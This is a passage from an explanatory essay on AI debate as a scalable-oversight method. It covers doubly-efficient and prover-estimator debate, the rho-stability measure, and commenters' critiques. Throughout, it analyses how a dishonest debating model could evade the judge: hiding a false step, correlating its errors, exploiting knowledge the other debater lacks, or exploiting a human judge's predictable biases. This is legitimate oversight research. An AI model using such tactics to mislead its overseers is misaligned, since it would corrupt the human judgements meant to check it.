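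Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* lists the three cases in which one of the best rules gives the wrong result, and in all of them the five aspects split three to two. Suppose the aspects are the five weekdays, and the question is which of two television channels has the better programmes on most days. Under this rule, the only good reply to an argument about Monday is one about Tuesday. If the first channel is better on Monday and Tuesday but worse on the other three days, its advocate mentions Monday. His opponent can't reply with Tuesday, because the first channel is better that day too, so the worse channel wins.

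A rule with only three mistakes never goes wrong on a case more lopsided than three to two. Suppose the first speaker could lose with four aspects in his favour. He would also lose with any three of those four, because having fewer arguments never helps him, so the rule would make at least five mistakes. If he could win with only one aspect in his favour, he would also win with that aspect and any one other, which again makes at least five. The best rules therefore fail in three of the 20 cases that divide three to two, and in none of the other 12.

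Even in close cases, the right side usually wins. Glazer and Rubinstein also count all mistakes equally, though they remark that it seems worse to go against five aspects than against three. But their debaters can't choose which five aspects the listener cares about. If a debater with a weak case could choose them, they would want to make the division close, because under the best rules the weaker side wins only when it is close.

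### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024), Alice writes out every step of her argument. Bob reads all of it before naming a step he thinks is wrong, so no one has to choose a branch blindly. The judge checks only the step Bob names, along with the earlier results it depends on.

Bob can find an error without relying on luck, by carrying out each step himself and comparing his results with Alice's. She would have to weigh each coin separately and record the result, and Bob could repeat the weighings and point to the coin that was a gram short. She also couldn't just claim to have searched for the factors of an enormous number, because she would have to write out the search.

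If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T (more exactly, T log T). In the simplest version, where the judge's answers are always consistent, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

The drawback of this method is the length of the arguments it requires. If an argument has 10,000 endpoints, Alice has to write out all of them and Bob has to be able to check them all, whereas a recursive debate would follow one path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, in the example of a large software change, the system that wrote the code would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method also can't handle arguments that are too long to write out, which are the ones recursive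 debate was meant for.

Barnes and Christiano remarked in 2020 that, with enough computing power to check every step, one could skip the complicated debate. Both sides could write out their full proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for flaws in every line.

Writing everything out makes it possible to find a hidden flaw, but noisy judgements still take a lot of work to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a second version of doubly-efficient debate for questions on which people disagree. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice can claim that three quarters of people would say a particular study has a clear flaw in its methods, rather than having to say whether it does. The debate then draws the answer to that step at random, with those odds. If Bob objects to her figure, a sample of people judge the study,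 and Alice wins if the proportion who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

So a debater can report a close judgement as close, but the guarantee still requires that the main question not be close. It covers only questions for which the full procedure would answer "yes" more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. For those questions, the honest debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time.

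The number of human judgements needed also depends on how sensitive the procedure is to people's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a small change in those answers changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, and the number of judgements they need grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the constants in their proof give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to test Alice's figure to within a sixth of a percentage point. A tighter proof could probably reduce that number greatly, but measuring a proportion twice as precisely by sampling would still take about four times as many judgements.

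## Measuring how easily an argument's conclusion flips

If 40 of 60 studies hold up, nine of them could fail and a majority would still remain, but if only 31 hold up, one failure would end the majority. Most arguments don't include a count that shows this so clearly. In the July 2026 version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a measure, rho-stability, that works for any decomposition with yes-or-no answers.

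The measure compares errors about the subclaims with the error they can cause in the conclusion. Suppose a debater assigns each subclaim a probability that is off by at most 5 percentage points. If the decomposition is 4-stable, the chance of getting the main answer wrong is at most four times 5 per cent, or 20 per cent. If it is 31-stable, the bound is 155 per cent, which rules nothing out.

To write this as a formula, let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them. Let z′ be a list of answers drawn at random according to the debater's beliefs. The decomposition is rho-stable if, for every e above zero and every way of drawing z′ such that

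P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ e for each subclaim i,

it is also true that

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ rho × e.

A decomposition that is 4-stable is also 5-stable, so "the rho of an argument" will mean the smallest value that works.

### Errors that come together

The first line of the formula limits each subclaim's own chance of being wrong (its marginal error), but it doesn't limit how often the errors coincide, which can matter a great deal.

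Suppose each of the 40 favourable studies has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, ten or more will fail about one time in 50,000. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of the time ten of them, chosen at random, fail together, and the rest of the time none fail. Each study still has a 5 per cent chance of failing, since it is among the ten a quarter of the time, but the majority disappears 20 per cent of the time. No other pattern that gives each study a 5 per cent chance of failing makes the majority disappear more often, which is why rho is 4 here.

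Brown-Cohen and colleagues must allow for the worst pattern because an opponent may choose it. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator (Bob) gives a probability for every possible combination of answers. When the prover (Alice) picks a subclaim to pursue, only Bob's probability for that subclaim carries over to the next round. She can expose a mistake in that probability, but not a strange correlation between two subclaims. A dishonest Bob could therefore make his errors coincide in whatever way best hides a lie about the main claim.

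Stability limits how well Bob can hide his error. Suppose the main claim is true, but Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply only a 20 per cent chance that it is. If rho is 4, he must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points about some subclaim, but if rho is 31, he might be wrong by less than 3 points about every one of them.

### Sets of answers that flip the result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the rho of a decomposition equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity used in the study of yes-or-no functions. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) traces the idea to Tal's 2013 work.

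To see how to calculate it, suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's identity document is genuine and at least two of her three referees are truthful. The document is in fact genuine, and all three referees are truthful. The approval would be wrong if the document were false or if any two referees were lying. These are the minimal sets of answers that flip the result when reversed together. Reversing any larger set that contains one of them also flips it.

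Now give each flipping set a weight of zero or more, so that the weights of all the sets containing any one answer add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this limit allows. In symbols, with w(B) for the weight of a flipping set B:

maximise the sum of w(B) over all flipping sets B,

subject to w(B) ≥ 0 for every B, and, for each answer i, the sum of w(B) over the sets B that contain i being at most 1.

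For the loan, the document can have a weight of 1 by itself. Each of the three pairs of referees can have a weight of ½, because each referee belongs to two pairs. The total is 2.5. If the weights had to be whole numbers, only one pair of referees could have a weight of 1, and the total would be 2. Mathematicians call this whole-number total block sensitivity. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes both totals as packing problems, in which the goal is to give the flipping sets as much total weight as possible while the sets containing any one answer have a combined weight of at most 1.

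For any pattern of errors by Bob, the weight of a set B is the chance that exactly the answers in B are wrong, divided by e. The chances of all the sets that contain a given answer add up to that answer's marginal error, which is at most e, so their weights add up to at most 1, the limit set above. The chance of a wrong conclusion is e times the total weight of the flipping sets, and the largest possible total is rho. If each of the four answers about the loan has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the approval has at most a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

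We can also get this number by giving each answer a weight. The weights in every flipping set must add up to at least 1, and we make the sum of all the weights as small as possible. For the loan, the document gets a weight of 1 and each referee gets ½, which again adds up to 2.5. The two methods always give the same total, by a standard theorem.

Li and colleagues use these second weights as the probabilities for a spot check. Bob would check the document 40 per cent of the time and each referee 20 per cent. If Alice claims that all four are sound and the approval is wrong, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking something false. If he chose evenly among the four, he would catch a false document only 25 per cent of the time.

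### When a conclusion needs a certain number of true subclaims

A simple formula covers counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out only the case of a two-thirds majority, but the same calculation gives the general result.

Suppose a conclusion needs at least t true subclaims, and s of them are true, where s is at least t. To flip the result, at least s − t + 1 of the true subclaims must turn out false. Call that number k. Give an equal weight to every set of k true subclaims, and raise it until the weights touching each subclaim add up to 1. Added over all s subclaims, these sums come to s. But that counts each set k times, once for each of its members, so the total weight is s/k. No other weights can do better, because every flipping set contains at least k true subclaims and uses up some of the allowance of each. Therefore

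rho = s / (s − t + 1).

For the 60 drug studies, t is 31. The last column of the table is 1/rho, the smallest chance of error in each study that could be enough to overturn the majority every time.

| Favourable studies (s) | Failures that overturn the majority | rho | Error per study that could always overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 25% |
| 33 | 3 | 11 | 9.1% |
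| 31 | 1 | 31 | 3.2% |

Rho rises slowly at first and then steeply. When all 60 studies are favourable, losing 20 of them only doubles rho, but losing another nine multiplies it by almost eight.

A narrow "no" is about as delicate as a narrow "yes". If only s of n subclaims are true and s is less than t, flipping the answer requires t − s of the n − s false subclaims to become true, so rho is (n − s)/(t − s). With 30 favourable studies out of 60, rho is 30, and with 20 it is about 3.6.

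A debater who makes the count closer therefore raises rho. When she moved the cutoff for a favourable study from three points to five, rho rose from 4 to 31. When she instead excluded the short studies, leaving 22 favourable out of 42, rho rose to 22. She could also keep the count as it was and argue that a drug needs the support of two thirds of the studies. Forty out of 60 would then be just enough, and rho would be 40.

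Much of this delicacy comes from requiring a yes-or-no verdict. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, uses a version of the measure for rules whose output can be any number from 0 to 1. This version multiplies the weight of each set by how far reversing that set moves the output. Suppose the judge reports the share of favourable studies instead of a verdict. Each study can then move the result by only one sixtieth, and the measure is 1 whether 40 studies are favourable or 31. An error of 5 points about every study changes the expected share by at most 5 points. The delicacy returns when someone has to decide whether to approve the drug, because that decision is again a yes or a no.

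### Long chains and hidden flaws

When a conclusion needs every step, a single false step flips it, so an argument with ten true steps has a rho of 10. The history of the painting's 14 sales has a rho of 14. If each sale record has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the history therefore has at worst a 70 per cent chance of being wrong, which happens when no two records are ever wrong together. If the errors are independent, the chance is 51 per cent.

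Rho measures how far doubt about the steps can spread, so a large value does no harm if there is hardly any doubt about them. If a computer has checked each of the ten steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of error on each, the conclusion has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong.

Alice can't make a long chain sturdier by splitting it into fewer pieces at a time. Suppose she has to defend 1,024 true steps and keeps dividing them in half. Each split has a rho of only 2, but she needs ten rounds to reach a single step, and the effect multiplies each round, reaching 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a rho of at least r, and every endpoint is a different question, an argument with k rounds has a sensitivity of at least rᵏ. Splitting every claim into 60 subclaims for four rounds would produce nearly 13 million endpoints, but if every split were as sturdy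 as the 40-study majority, the four rounds would multiply an error by at most 256.

A chain that contains a false step, by contrast, has a rho of 1. In the factoring example, nine of Alice's ten claims about intervals are true and one is false, so the right conclusion is that x is not prime. To flip that conclusion, Bob would have to be wrong about the false interval and right about the other nine, so his chance of flipping it is at most his chance of being wrong about that interval. With several false steps, he would have to be wrong about all of them, and rho would still be 1.

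This measure doesn't show whether an argument has a hidden flaw. The factoring argument is as stable as an argument can be, though neither debater can find its flaw. A correct ten-step proof has a rho of 10, though anyone may be able to check each step in a minute. Whether a flaw is hidden depends on what the debaters can work out, while stability depends on the rule and the true answers and would be the same if both debaters knew everything.

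The two are easy to confuse because a liar who hides a single false step usually presents an argument that would be very unstable if it were true. If all ten intervals had been free of factors, rho would have been 10.

### The definition of 2025 and its correction

The first version of the prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently. It limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability, the chance that the subclaim is true given the answers to the subclaims before it. It also required rho to be below 1, so the conclusion had to be more certain than its parts. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a short introduction to the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), gives the example of Bob, who believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. An error of 10 points in each subclaim becomes an error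 of 5 points in the main claim, so rho is one half.

This is possible because a limit on conditional errors keeps errors from clustering. However many studies have already failed, the next one has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing. A majority vote then averages the errors out, much as it does when 40 studies fail independently and lose their majority once in 50,000 times. The pattern in which ten studies fail together breaks the limit, because once one study has failed, nine of the other 39 fail too, so each of those 39 has a 23 per cent chance of failing.

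In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called the definition "pretty strong". If the error in a conclusion has to be smaller than the largest error among its parts, the definition excludes every argument whose errors add up, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

The July 2026 version of the paper reports that this definition caused an error in the earlier version's main theorem. It corrects the theorem by limiting marginal errors instead. The old and new scales are not comparable, so a rho of one half from the 2025 discussions has no equivalent under the new definition.

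Under the new definition, rho is at least 1 unless the subclaims make no difference to the conclusion. If a set of answers would flip the result, and they are all wrong together with probability e, then each has a marginal error of e and the conclusion is also wrong with probability e. So if Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, there is no guarantee that he should give the main claim more than 90 per cent, however much evidence there is.

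The correction also weakens Barnes's objection, because a ten-step proof no longer fails the definition outright. It has a rho of 10, and prover-estimator debate scales its rewards by rho, so Alice can use the proof but gets a smaller reward for it. Barnes had added that stability trades off against compactness, and that debates should be judged by how quickly they produce evidence about which side is dishonest. This fits well with the way rho multiplies from round to round, since a short argument with a high rho can be better than a long one with a low rho. Two rounds at 10 multiply an error by up to 100, while four rounds at 4 multiply it by up to 256.

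### What the number leaves out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure rho at the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. Li and colleagues measure it at the answers Alice claims, which everyone can see, so they can use it in a test. The two values are the same if Alice is honest, but they can differ if she lies. Suppose she says that 40 studies are favourable when only 30 are. Rho is then 4 at her claimed answers and 30 at the true ones.

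Even when the answers are known, rho can be hard to calculate, because sixty subclaims have more than a billion billion possible sets. A count is manageable because all its subclaims play the same part, but a tangled legal argument may have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mostly assume that each claim splits into a small, fixed number of subclaims. Li and colleagues also mention a rough ceiling. If flipping the result takes errors in at least a certain share of the subclaims, rho is at most 1 divided by that share. Overturning the 40-study majority takes errors in ten of the 60 studies, or a sixth, so rho is at most 6.

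Rho also shows that a count is close but not why. It is 22 whether a debater excluded the short studies to get 22 favourable out of 42, or researchers never ran any short studies and the evidence stands at 22 out of 42.

The measure doesn't detect a cutoff inside a subclaim. The landlord who wants to call his tenant unreliable asks the judge to accept two things, that she paid after midnight and that one late payment makes a tenant unreliable. If both are true, rho is 2, and if either is false, rho is 1. Even a strict limit on rho would allow this argument, because the decomposition contains only the answer "late" or "not late", not the narrow margin between the time of the payment and midnight. If the landlord persuades everyone to treat the midnight question as the whole dispute, only one subclaim is left and rho is 1, the best possible score, even though the decision now depends entirely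 on a question no one can answer.

The measure also doesn't capture vague wording. Its definition assumes that each subclaim has one true answer, but a claim with two meanings, like the one about how much water the iceberg displaces, can have a different answer for each meaning. If a debater switches between the meanings, there is no single argument for which to measure rho.

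## Prover-estimator debate: scoring probabilities instead of hunting for the flaw

An honest debater who can't settle a crux usually still knows something about it. The tenant's defender knows the tenant's last payment is about as likely to have been late as on time. Bob knows one of Alice's five coins is fake, but not which one. This knowledge hardly helps him in a plain recursive debate, but prover-estimator debate lets him state it as probabilities. Alice, who wrote the subclaims, then has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

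### The protocol step by step

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Before they start, the organisers choose d, the number of times the debate will split a claim, and a value for rho, which sets how delicate an honest argument may be. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate about a yes-or-no question then runs like this:

1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The organisers draw a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice receives 1/rho^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
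3. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. Nine subclaims have 512 combinations.
5. The organisers draw one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and work out what it implies about the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she declared, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
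6. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it becomes his latest probability, and the debate returns to step 3.
7. After d splits, Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right for the last time. A human judge decides the remaining subclaim, and Alice gains or loses by comparison with the judge's answer.

The reward for a split is

(1/rho^k) × a × (outcome − p),

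where p is Bob's earlier probability and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number a is 1 if Alice declared p too low, −1 if she declared it too high, and 0 if she declared it about right. The round number k counts down from d to 1, and it is 0 for the judge's check, so the stakes grow by a factor of rho each round. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Alice must declare a direction before Bob gives his probabilities for the new subclaims, so she is predicting an inconsistency. The judge acts only at the end. In the 2025 version, which Brown-Cohen and Irving describe, the judge also had to decide in every round whether Bob's new probabilities were consistent with his old one.

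At the last step, the organisers ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, for the evidence that the judge will examine. This stops her from adapting the evidence to how the debate went.

Bob writes no subclaims and chooses no branch. Only the prover can build a knife-edge crux or steer the debate towards one.

### Why the rewards grow

Suppose 40 of the 60 drug studies are favourable, and the question is whether most are. Alice answers yes. The organisers have set rho at 4 and allow one split, after which the judge can check a single study. Alice can therefore earn at most 1/16 at the opening, 1/4 for exposing an inconsistency and 1 at the final check.

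If Bob honestly gives a probability of 100 per cent, Alice receives 1/16, or 0.0625, and nothing afterwards. If he lies and says 20 per cent, her opening reward falls to 0.0125 on average, and she declares his estimate too low. If Bob then tells the truth about the studies, they make the majority certain, and Alice receives a quarter of the 80-point difference between that certainty and his estimate, or 0.2.

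Bob might instead give probabilities for the studies that again imply a 20 per cent chance of a majority. Because rho is 4, his probability for at least one favourable study must then be at least 20 percentage points too low. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms it, and she receives at least 0.2. Either way, she ends with at least 0.2125, more than three times what she would have received if Bob had been honest.

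If every stage had the same stakes, Bob would gain from the lie, because he would save 0.8 at the opening and lose only 0.2 at the final check.

### The nine coins again

In the earlier coin debate, Alice did better by lying than by telling the truth. In a simpler version, the debaters have made only one weighing, of all nine coins together, and found them five grams short. They know that exactly four coins are genuine but nothing about any particular coin. The laboratory will test one coin, so there is one split, and the organisers have set rho at 5. The three stages are then worth up to 0.04, 0.2 and 1.

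Alice claims that most of the coins are genuine. Bob gives this a probability of zero, so she gets nothing at the opening. She lists the nine coins as her subclaims. There are 126 ways to choose four coins from nine, and Bob gives each set the same probability, 1/126, of being the four genuine ones. Each coin is in 56 of the 126 sets, so its probability of being genuine is 56/126, or 4/9.

Every combination the organisers can draw has exactly four genuine coins, so most of the coins in it are fake. This agrees with Bob's opening estimate of zero, so Alice can't gain from an inconsistency.

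She still has to choose a coin for the laboratory. If she declares Bob's 4/9 too low, she gains 5/9 when the coin is genuine and loses 4/9 when it is a fake. She can't tell the coins apart, so her choice is genuine four times in nine, and her average gain is

(4/9 × 5/9) − (5/9 × 4/9) = 0.

Declaring it too high gives the same average. Her lie earns nothing, whereas the true answer would have earned 0.04.

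Bob's figure of 4/9 is badly wrong for every coin, since each is either genuine or not, but his answer to the main question is exactly right because he gave a probability for each combination. If he had treated the coins as independent, each with a 4/9 chance of being genuine, his figures would have implied a 37 per cent chance that at least five were genuine. Alice could then have declared his estimate of zero too low and earned about 0.07 on average without knowing anything about any coin.

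The combinations let Bob say that at least one subclaim is false without saying which. In the original version, where coins 1 to 5 contain exactly one fake, he gives each of those five an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, but no chance that all five are. In the factoring example, he gives each of the ten intervals a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, but is certain that one of them contains a factor. If Alice splits an interval into ten more, he gives each smaller one a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor. The judge will almost certainly find no factor in the interval Alice finally chooses, but she gains almost nothing from this because Bob has already predicted it.

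This also removes the incentive to swap a bad case for a coin flip. If Bob puts the crux at 50 per cent and Alice knows no more than he does, she is as likely to gain half a point as to lose half a point. Bob doesn't have to work out whether she manufactured the close question or found it in the evidence.

He still has to judge which pieces of evidence are correlated. Weighing the coins together settled that, but few disputes have such a convenient test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post about handing AI safety research to AI systems, warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

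### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is an estimator of limited size who keeps her average reward to at most

P(her opening answer is right) / rho^(d+1) + η.

The organisers can make η (eta) as small as they like, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator. On average, Alice earns at most η if she always lies, and at most η plus 70 per cent of the honest reward if she is right about 70 per cent of questions.

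The theorem puts no condition on Alice's argument. The limit on her reward holds even if she splits a claim as delicately as possible, into subclaims that neither debater can answer. Bob chooses probabilities for the combinations so that the organisers get the right result when they apply Alice's own rule to them, as he did with the coins. He therefore doesn't rely on being nearly right about each subclaim, which wouldn't be enough when rho is large, because tiny errors about the subclaims can then add up to a large error about the conclusion. Stability matters only for showing that an honest prover can earn her reward.

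A judge could achieve soundness simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, as Barnes pointed out in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The theorem is useful because the rules that make prover-estimator debate sound also reward honest provers with sufficiently stable arguments.

The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a particular lie may still succeed. Li and colleagues designed their later protocol to remove this weakness. It gives Bob a known minimum chance of catching a false answer to each question, whatever Alice does.

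### How the proof builds an estimator

The proof starts with a fixed strategy for Alice and constructs a strategy for Bob in response. Bob begins by giving every combination of answers the same probability. He then looks for any pattern in Alice's behaviour that would let her tell his probabilities from the truth, and adjusts them so that it no longer does.

Suppose there are thousands of sets of coins like the one above, and Alice always chooses the shiniest coin and says Bob's probability for it is too low. If the shiniest coin is genuine in 60 per cent of the sets and Bob gives it 44 per cent, she gains 0.16 on average. Bob can remove her gain without knowing anything about shininess. He runs a copy of Alice to see which coin she would choose, and raises his probability for that coin.

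Brown-Cohen and colleagues make these adjustments by online gradient descent, a standard method that makes a small correction after each error. Bob continues until no simple test that uses Alice's strategy can find an average difference of more than δ (delta) between his answers and the true ones. He needs at most a fixed multiple of 2^q/δ² corrections, so halving δ quadruples the limit and each extra subclaim doubles it.

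After that, Alice can earn very little from any split. Her reward depends on a combination of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. If the organisers used the true answers instead, her average reward would change by less than δ, because a larger change would be a pattern that Bob would have removed. With the true answers, she gains only if she can tell whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low. Bob removed those patterns in the round before, so this also earns her less than δ. Each round therefore earns her less than 2δ in total, and the rest of her reward is the opening reward, which depends on how often her answers are right.

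Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure in practice. Each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, which could take exponential computation to find. The finished estimator doesn't need those answers, because it consists only of a list of corrections and some calls to a copy of Alice. The proof therefore shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one.

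### Whether training would find that estimator

A real Bob has to learn good probabilities from the rewards he gets in debates. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she thought the existence of a small estimator was too weak a result to matter in practice.

The order of play makes the problem harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty wins in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. Alice has to lead because the proof can construct Bob's strategy only after hers is fixed. If she changes her strategy, he may need different probabilities. The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her.

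Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than a guarantee that one honest strategy is best against every opponent. They also expect training to be less stable, since Bob's winning reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory mostly studied the debate game with a known judge and ignored the learning. They treat debate as a problem of learning from a judge over many rounds, and find cases in which adversarial debate is not the best way to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under prover-estimator rules and found that the theory's incentives did not produce the behaviour it predicts.

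Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked, because the reward falls below a known level if she often lies. But this limit holds only when Bob replies well, so a high reward could mean that Alice is honest or that Bob is a poor estimator.

### What it costs to admit close arguments

The organisers can admit more delicate arguments by choosing a larger rho, but this makes honesty less profitable. An honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns only the opening reward, 1/rho^(d+1). Suppose another Alice lies about a share g of the questions. The theorem limits her to (1 − g)/rho^(d+1) + η. Honesty is sure to pay better only if

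η < g / rho^(d+1).

The limit on Bob's size grows with 1/η², so it grows with rho^(2(d+1)).

Suppose each claim has nine subclaims and needs at least five of them to be true. Rho is 1.8 if all nine are true and 5 if only five are. The table compares these two cases for debates with three splits.

| | Nine of nine true | Five of nine true |
|---|---|---|
| rho | 1.8 | 5 |
| Honest reward, 1/rho⁴ | 0.095 | 0.0016 |
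| Factor in the limit on Bob's size, rho⁸ | about 110 | about 390,000 |
| How often an honest argument may fail | 1 question in 1,050 | 1 question in 62,500 |

The last row comes from another theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which guarantees that Alice answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly in equilibrium. The theorem requires her to have suitable arguments for almost every question. She could lose as much as a whole point if an argument fails, so when the honest reward is only 0.0016, even rare failures could cancel it.

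The organisers choose rho before the debate, so the value needed for the most delicate argument they want to admit applies to every argument. If they set rho at 5 to admit bare majorities, Alice also receives only 0.0016 when all nine of her subclaims are true.

The limit on Bob's size grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because it contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is about 134 million for nine subclaims and about 10^54 for the 60 drug studies. Bob needs up to 2^q corrections (times other factors), each of which may change 2^q probabilities, and the proof includes another factor of 2^q for writing out all his probabilities. The theory therefore assumes small splits of a fixed size.

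Bob can be much smaller when each split is small. Suppose Alice has to defend a chain of eight true steps. If she lists them all at once, q and rho are both 8, d is 1, and the honest reward is 1/64. If she halves the chain three times, q and rho are both 2, d is 3, and the reward is 1/16. With the halvings, the formula for Bob's size gives a value roughly two million times smaller. The chain as a whole is equally delicate in both cases, but the opening reward includes one extra factor of rho, which is smaller when each split is small.

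Bob's size also determines whether the protocol saves any work. The limit on his size grows at least as fast as rho^(2d), while the full argument has q^d endpoints, so for deep arguments the limit can be smaller than the full argument only if rho² is less than q. With nine subclaims, rho must be below 3, so at least seven of the nine must be true. By this formula, allowing majorities of five out of nine would save nothing compared with having the debaters write out the whole argument.

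These figures come from an upper limit, and a much smaller estimator may be enough in practice. But Li and colleagues prove that some of the work is unavoidable, because rho multiplies from one split to the next. If no two endpoints ask the same question, a checker who is right with probability 1 − a needs at least (1 − 2a)r^d human judgements, where r is the smallest rho of any split. For 95 per cent reliability after three splits, that is six judgements when r is 1.8 and 113 when r is 5. The result applies to any protocol that can ask for human judgements but can't use knowledge of how people reach them. Their protocol comes close to this minimum, so the number of judgements needn't grow as fast as the limit on Bob's size does here.

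### When Alice knows something that Bob doesn't

Alice may know more than Bob about a crux that looks like a coin flip to him. Suppose the tenant's bank is willing to show the judge the exact time of her last payment, and the landlord has already seen it. Bob honestly gives a 50 per cent chance that the payment was late. The landlord, as prover, chooses this subclaim, correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and gains half a point every time.

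Private knowledge can even let a debater earn a higher reward by lying than by being honest. Suppose four of nine coins are known fakes, and Bob has good reason to think the other five are genuine. Alice has secretly swapped one of the five for a fake, so most of the coins are now fakes. She answers that most are genuine. Bob gives this a probability of 99 per cent, so with rho at 5 and one split she receives nearly all of the opening reward of 0.04. She accepts his estimate for the main claim, then chooses the coin she swapped and declares his estimate for it too high. The laboratory finds that the coin is fake, and she receives at least another 0.99.

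If she had truthfully said that most were fakes, she would have received the same 0.99 but almost nothing at the opening. The rules don't require her later declarations to agree with her first answer. They rely on Bob's opening estimate being as good as her knowledge, but in this case it is worse.

A commenter called Gurkenglas raised this problem under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asking what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can use the same methods of reasoning, as two copies of one language model could. Gurkenglas answered that there were probably good reasons for the assumption, but he couldn't find it stated. Irving agreed that the paper had failed to make it explicit.

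In the theorem, Bob can run copies of Alice as part of his reasoning. He could predict that she would declare his estimate for the swapped coin too high, and lower it in advance. But this works only if the copy knows about the swap. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can attend to her thoughts or to the material she has seen. If she is a stronger model, or a very different one, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. He wrote that any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

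Two copies of a model meet this condition reasonably well if they have read the same documents, but not if Alice ran an experiment and Bob sees only her report. She can then choose a subclaim about a measurement she left out, and even an estimator who reasons perfectly can't know the result.

### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

The theorem also treats the human judge's answers to the final subclaims as correct. If the judge can't tell whether the tenant paid before midnight and always rules in the tenant's favour, the ruling is predictable even though the time of payment is still uncertain. Bob then has to predict the ruling, and a prover who knows the judge's habits better than he does can exploit them.

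Charlie Steiner, another commenter under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. He thought Alice would have the advantage, because she writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Bob could try to predict the judge's biased answers, but those answers might contradict each other. Alice could then catch him either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself.

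Suppose the question is whether an old bridge needs repair. Alice can split it into subclaims with a negative tone, such as "the supports have decayed", which the judge tends to reject, or a positive tone, such as "new supports would make the bridge safer", which the judge tends to accept. Because of this bias, the answer depends on her wording, whereas with an unbiased judge any sound way of splitting the question would give the same answer. Bob has to give his opening probability before he sees the wording. If he says 50 per cent, Alice can call that too low and use the positive wording, or call it too high and use the negative wording.

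If Bob can run a copy of Alice, he could find out which wording she will use, predict the judge's biased answers, and give an opening probability that matches them. Alice would no longer catch him in a contradiction, but the opening reward would go to whichever answer the judge's bias supports, so training would teach her to give that answer.

Irving replied to Steiner by dividing the problem in two. Debate is a way to get the answer people would reach by checking every branch of the argument, but with less work. It is therefore safe only if that full check would give safe answers despite small disturbances, and if training leads the debaters to one of those answers. A systematic bias can make the full check go wrong even without debate. He called this a big issue. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors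 in scalable oversight.

His reply pointed to a partial remedy that Irving (2025) had set out the month before in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1 per cent, but nobody knows which. Bob may then choose up to 1 per cent of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that survives every choice Bob could make. If Bob could overrule the judge on one of nine coins, a claim that rests on five genuine coins would fail, but one that rests on seven would hold.

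Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking that copy which answers to overrule, so that Bob can't invent his objections as he goes along. The organisers can then test the copy on a sample of questions to see whether it overrules too many. But the copy would have to work through a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

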